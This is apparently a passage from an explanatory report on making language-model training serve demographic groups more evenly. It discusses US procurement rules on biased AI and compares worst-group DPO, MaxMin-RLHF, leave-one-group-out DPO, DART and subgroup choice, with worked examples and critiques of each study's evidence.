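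The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, told the General Services Administration that its draft clause relied on vague standards and would be hard to implement. According to the same 商傳媒 summary, the alliance argued that perfect accuracy is impossible because language models generate answers probabilistically, and it asked the government to require only "commercially reasonable efforts". Its members sell to the government and would benefit from a looser standard, but the technical point is sound, because in the hiring tests an instruction to be fair stopped working once a few realistic details were added. Will reports that some of those who had commented on the draft were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

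Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the rules are too weak because the memo lets suppliers evaluate their own systems and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. If she is right, a supplier could report good results from simple tests like those Karvonen and Marks' models passed, and the agency might never see how the model behaves when the prompt includes a real job advertisement.

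## Which training methods spread the benefit more evenly?

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all training examples, so a model can reach a low loss while serving a large group well and a small one badly, even if the developer never intended this. Some newer methods change what training minimises, while others keep the usual loss and change the examples.

### Average loss and worst-group loss

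Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority, and a developer has to choose between two fine-tuned versions of the same model. Version P has a loss of 0.1 for majority users and 0.5 for minority users. Version Q has a loss of 0.2 for both. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 for P and 0.20 for Q, so a developer who minimises the average chooses P. A developer who minimises the largest group loss chooses Q, because its largest group loss is 0.2 and P's is 0.5.

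Choosing Q instead of P cuts the minority's loss by 60% but doubles the majority's. Q would have the lower average loss only if the minority made up more than a quarter of users.

The developer could also give the two groups equal weight, whatever their size. This too favours Q, because P's average is then 0.3. But a policy with losses of 0.05 and 0.3 would beat Q under equal weighting, with an average of 0.175, while the worst-group rule would still favour Q.

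The worst-group rule gives a developer no reason to level down, because raising only the majority's loss never reduces the largest loss. But the rule rates Q and a policy with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 equally, so it needs a tie-breaker to avoid harming the majority without helping the minority.

### Putting the worst-served group first

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-group rule to DPO. If *L*(π, *g*) is the average DPO loss of model π on the preference pairs from group *g*, their aim is to

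minimise over π: max over *g* of *L*(π, *g*).

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group. A high loss raises the group's weight, and a higher weight makes the group's examples change the model more. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, and each round multiplies a group's weight by e^loss and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Losses of 0.1 and 0.5 would change the weights to 0.40 and 0.60. After ten rounds at the same losses, the second group would have 98% of the weight. The procedure also corrects for group size, so a group doesn't lose influence by having fewer examples.

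The researchers trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Each training example paired a country's most popular answer with another option chosen at random. Compared with ordinary training, the worst-group version, which here used a close relative of DPO, reduced the largest loss, improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

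The base model already performed poorly on two countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a model can perform poorly even on a large group.

The method also adds the group's name to the prompt, which lets the model learn different answers for different groups. This requires identifying each user's group, and Haq and Saldías found that stating an identity can make a chatbot refuse more often. People who disagree with most people in their country also gain nothing, because only the most popular answer in each country counted as right.

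A low DPO loss doesn't guarantee a low rate of harmful answers either, because the loss measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. In the earlier example of the Muslim and Christian families, the DPO loss after training is 0.13 for both. A worst-group rule based on this loss would treat both groups as equally well served, even though 21% of answers about the Muslim family are still hostile, compared with 3% of answers about the Christian family. To equalize the remaining harm, a developer would have to weight the groups by their rates of harmful answers.

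### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of raters. They prove that training on a single reward model must leave a group short of what it could have had, by an amount whose lower bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. If *F*(π, *u*) is the average score that group *u*'s reward model gives to π's answers, their method aims to

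maximise over π: min over *u* of *F*(π, *u*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Developers often don't know which group each rater belongs to, so the method infers it. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Developers need to collect several choices from each rater and decide how many groups to look for. Raters in the same group have similar preferences, but not necessarily the same race or religion.

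The main test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When majority raters outnumbered minority raters by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's, in percent (majority / minority).

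| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, raters 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| One reward model, raters 1 to 1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The minority did 10 to 15 points better with MaxMin-RLHF than with the single reward model in the first row. But the raters that MaxMin-RLHF learned from appear to have been evenly split, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the minority did 2 to 8 points better with MaxMin-RLHF, and the majority also did slightly better. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 served as both the raters and the judge, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

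The formula also requires developers to put the reward models on a common scale, which can't be determined from the raters' choices. Only differences between scores affect how well a reward model fits those choices, so adding 5 to every score for one group would leave the fit unchanged but could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead measures each answer's advantage relative to the rewards of its own preference group, which may avoid this problem.

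### What worst-group training costs

*MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train because the groups' goals conflict, and resource-intensive because it needs several reward models. Ramesh's method avoids the reward models but needs a group label for every preference pair. Raters may not want to disclose their religion or sexuality, and without those labels, developers can't give the affected groups extra weight.

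Small groups also give noisy estimates. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts about each of 20 groups, and a developer tests it with 20 prompts per group. There is about a 59% chance that at least one group will appear to have a rate of 25% or more. A developer who then trained for the worst-looking group would be responding to a difference produced by chance. *TPO* (2026) extends group-robust DPO to allow for uncertainty within each group. Mathematically, greater uncertainty makes the model less confident about preferences.

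A group's loss may also be high because its raters disagree with each other. If a group's raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, no model can get the group's average loss below 0.67, whereas a group whose raters split 95 to 5 can reach 0.20. Worst-group training would keep adding weight to the first group even after the model had learned all it could from that group's ratings.

Finally, the majority may lose, as it does under policy Q. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they suggest a compromise between average and worst-group performance. A simple version would minimise (1 − λ) × average loss + λ × largest group loss, where λ is between 0 and 1. In the example, the developer would choose Q once λ exceeded one-sixth. Ramesh and colleagues also found that their method had no significant advantage over ordinary training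 when groups had similar amounts of data and were about equally hard to learn.

### Protection for a group left out of training

A developer may not need training examples about every group. Brito and colleagues tested this idea with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had done unusually well in their audit. They built DPO pairs from adversarial prompts about minorities, using a refusal from Gemini as the preferred answer and Llama's own harmful answer as the rejected one.

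They removed every prompt about Native Americans from the training data, then tested the model on about 2,000 such prompts. Its defence rate, the share of answers that were not harmful, rose from 0.32 to 0.73. In a second experiment, they left out the adversarial technique that the model had handled worst. The defence rate against that technique rose from 0.06 to 0.39, which suggests that the model had learned more than to recognise the techniques in its training data.

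This is good evidence that protection can spread between groups, but it doesn't show that protection became more equal. The paper gives no post-training defence rates for the groups in the data. If those rates rose even more, the gap could have widened even though every group gained. Native Americans were also a fairly easy test, because the model already defended them almost as well as the average group. Disabled people, whom most models defended poorly, would have been a harder test.

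The researchers also didn't check whether the model refused harmless prompts more often, which is a risk when every preferred answer is a refusal. The training may have affected other abilities that nobody measured. Llama-3.2-1B is also far smaller than leading chatbots.

### Teaching a model when groups differ

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *DART* that training a model to recognise relevant differences between groups can lead it to justify correct answers with prejudiced claims. In one example, a user asks whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model's answer is a bland, incorrect no. After training, it answers yes, but on the grounds that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

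Pan and colleagues call this "harm drift". Their method tries to repair it in three steps:

1. **Distil.** A stronger model, DeepSeek-Chat, receives 4,800 questions with the correct verdict on whether a real group difference matters, and writes a short explanation for each. The smaller model trains on these.
2. **Audit.** The original and trained models answer 1,624 new questions. A toxicity classifier flags explanations that have become more toxic, and a language model judges whether they are really more harmful.
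3. **Repair.** DeepSeek-Chat writes a safer explanation for each confirmed case. The smaller model trains on these together with the original examples, and sees the more severe cases more often.

Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the first step and was on questions where the groups should be treated alike. Accuracy on those questions rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. The repair step reduced harmful cases from 435 to 119.

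The researchers measured that reduction on the same test questions they had used to train the model in the repair step, so it is less impressive than it looks. The audit's figures also conflict. An explanation's toxicity score had to rise by more than 0.01 to count, but 95% of the trained model's explanations scored below 0.00013. At most about 5% could have met the threshold, yet the audit reports 26.8%.

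A test on a separate dataset, HateCheck, provides better evidence about groups. HateCheck contains hateful statements about seven target groups and harmless sentences that mention them. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 1, and the table gives the median for Llama's responses in units of 0.00001. The effect size is the share of comparisons in which the trained model's response was more toxic than the original model's, minus the share in which it was less toxic.

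| Target group | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 6.2 | 4.0 | −0.70 |
| Immigrants | 5.2 | 3.8 | −0.65 |
| Trans people | 17.5 | 3.9 | −0.56 |
| Gay people | 8.7 | 4.0 | −0.52 |
| Black people | 4.8 | 4.0 | −0.41 |
| Disabled people | 6.4 | 4.5 | −0.32 |
| Women | 4.7 | 4.4 | −0.17 |

Toxicity fell for all seven groups, with the largest effect sizes for Muslims, immigrants and trans people. Median toxicity also became much more even across groups, with the highest median falling from 3.7 times the lowest to 1.2 times. The original model's rate of failing to give a valid answer ranged from 25% for prompts about women to 38% for prompts about Muslims, while the trained model always answered.

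But even the highest starting score, 0.000175, is so close to zero that readers might not notice the improvement. Scores from a hate-speech classifier also moved in the opposite direction, rising by 62% on HateCheck. The rise was only 4.6% on prompts the original model had answered. Pan and colleagues argue that the classifier gives higher scores when a group's name appears near an accusation, even if the reply rebuts the accusation. When people read the responses with the largest increases, they judged 7.8% to be hateful and over 83% harmless.

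Another benchmark, HolisticBias, illustrates the problem of small groups. Median toxicity more than doubled for sexual orientation, but that category had only two prompts.

The four methods have different requirements, and their tests left out different people:

| Method | What it needs | Who gained | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group preference training (Ramesh and colleagues) | Group labels in training and in use | The worst-served of five countries | Minorities within each country |
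| MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Several choices from each rater, and a reward model per group | Simulated minority raters, and majority raters slightly | Real people and demographic groups |
| DPO with one group left out (Brito and colleagues) | Harmful answers about other groups, paired with refusals | Native Americans | Majorities, and refusals of harmless prompts |
| DART (Pan and colleagues) | Questions with agreed verdicts, and a stronger model | Seven target groups, by small amounts | Majorities on HateCheck, and user groups |

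None of these studies trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

### Choosing the groups

Any method that weights groups depends on how the developer defines them, and the obvious definition can be wrong. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on three sets of images and one set of online comments. To train the classifier that detected toxic comments, they selected data so that whether a comment mentioned gender usually predicted whether it was toxic. They also divided the comments into two groups by whether they mentioned religion. The gender shortcut worked for 95% of training comments in one group and 80% in the other, but only half the time in the final test.

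A developer checking such a classifier on data like the training set would see a gap between the two religion groups. Reweighting the groups to close that gap would not stop the classifier from using the shortcut, because between 80% and 95% of the examples in any mixture of the two fit it. Grouping comments by both gender mention and toxicity lets the developer give more weight in training to comments that don't fit the shortcut.

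The next table shows average accuracy for two common methods, worst-group training and resampling (which draws equally from every group). It covers the worse-served of the two groups in which the developer would notice the gap.

| How the researchers grouped the data | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| By the groups with the visible gap | 0.694 | 0.072 |
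| At random | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| By the shortcut and the right answer | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| By all three | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by the visible gap worked no better than grouping at random, and it made overall performance worse in 10 of 16 experiments. The performance measure was AUC, which for the comments is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Depending on the grouping, overall AUC rose by more than 0.07 or fell by as much as 0.08.

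These were classifiers with an artificial bias, not chatbots, and in practice a developer seldom knows the cause of a gap so precisely. But developers could make the same mistake with language models. If a chatbot serves Black users worse because it misreads African American English (AAE), grouping its training data by race mixes Black users who write in AAE with those who don't. Grouping by dialect might do more to close the racial gap. The earlier experiments in steering models towards AAE, or towards recognising race, also targeted a suspected cause.

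Worst-group training can also miss gaps within a group when the groups are too broad. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapts the method to reduce stereotypes in BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words. In some of the versions tested, the groups are gender and religion, so training could improve the overall result for religion and still leave Muslims far behind Christians.

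Finer categories don't necessarily make training worse; Alloula and colleagues found no significant difference when they split their groups further. Labels with errors can also be good enough if they describe the right attribute. With as many as half the labels for the shortcut groups corrupted, worst-group accuracy was still 0.741, compared with 0.705 without any correction. This is encouraging for dialect labels, which developers would usually have to estimate with software.
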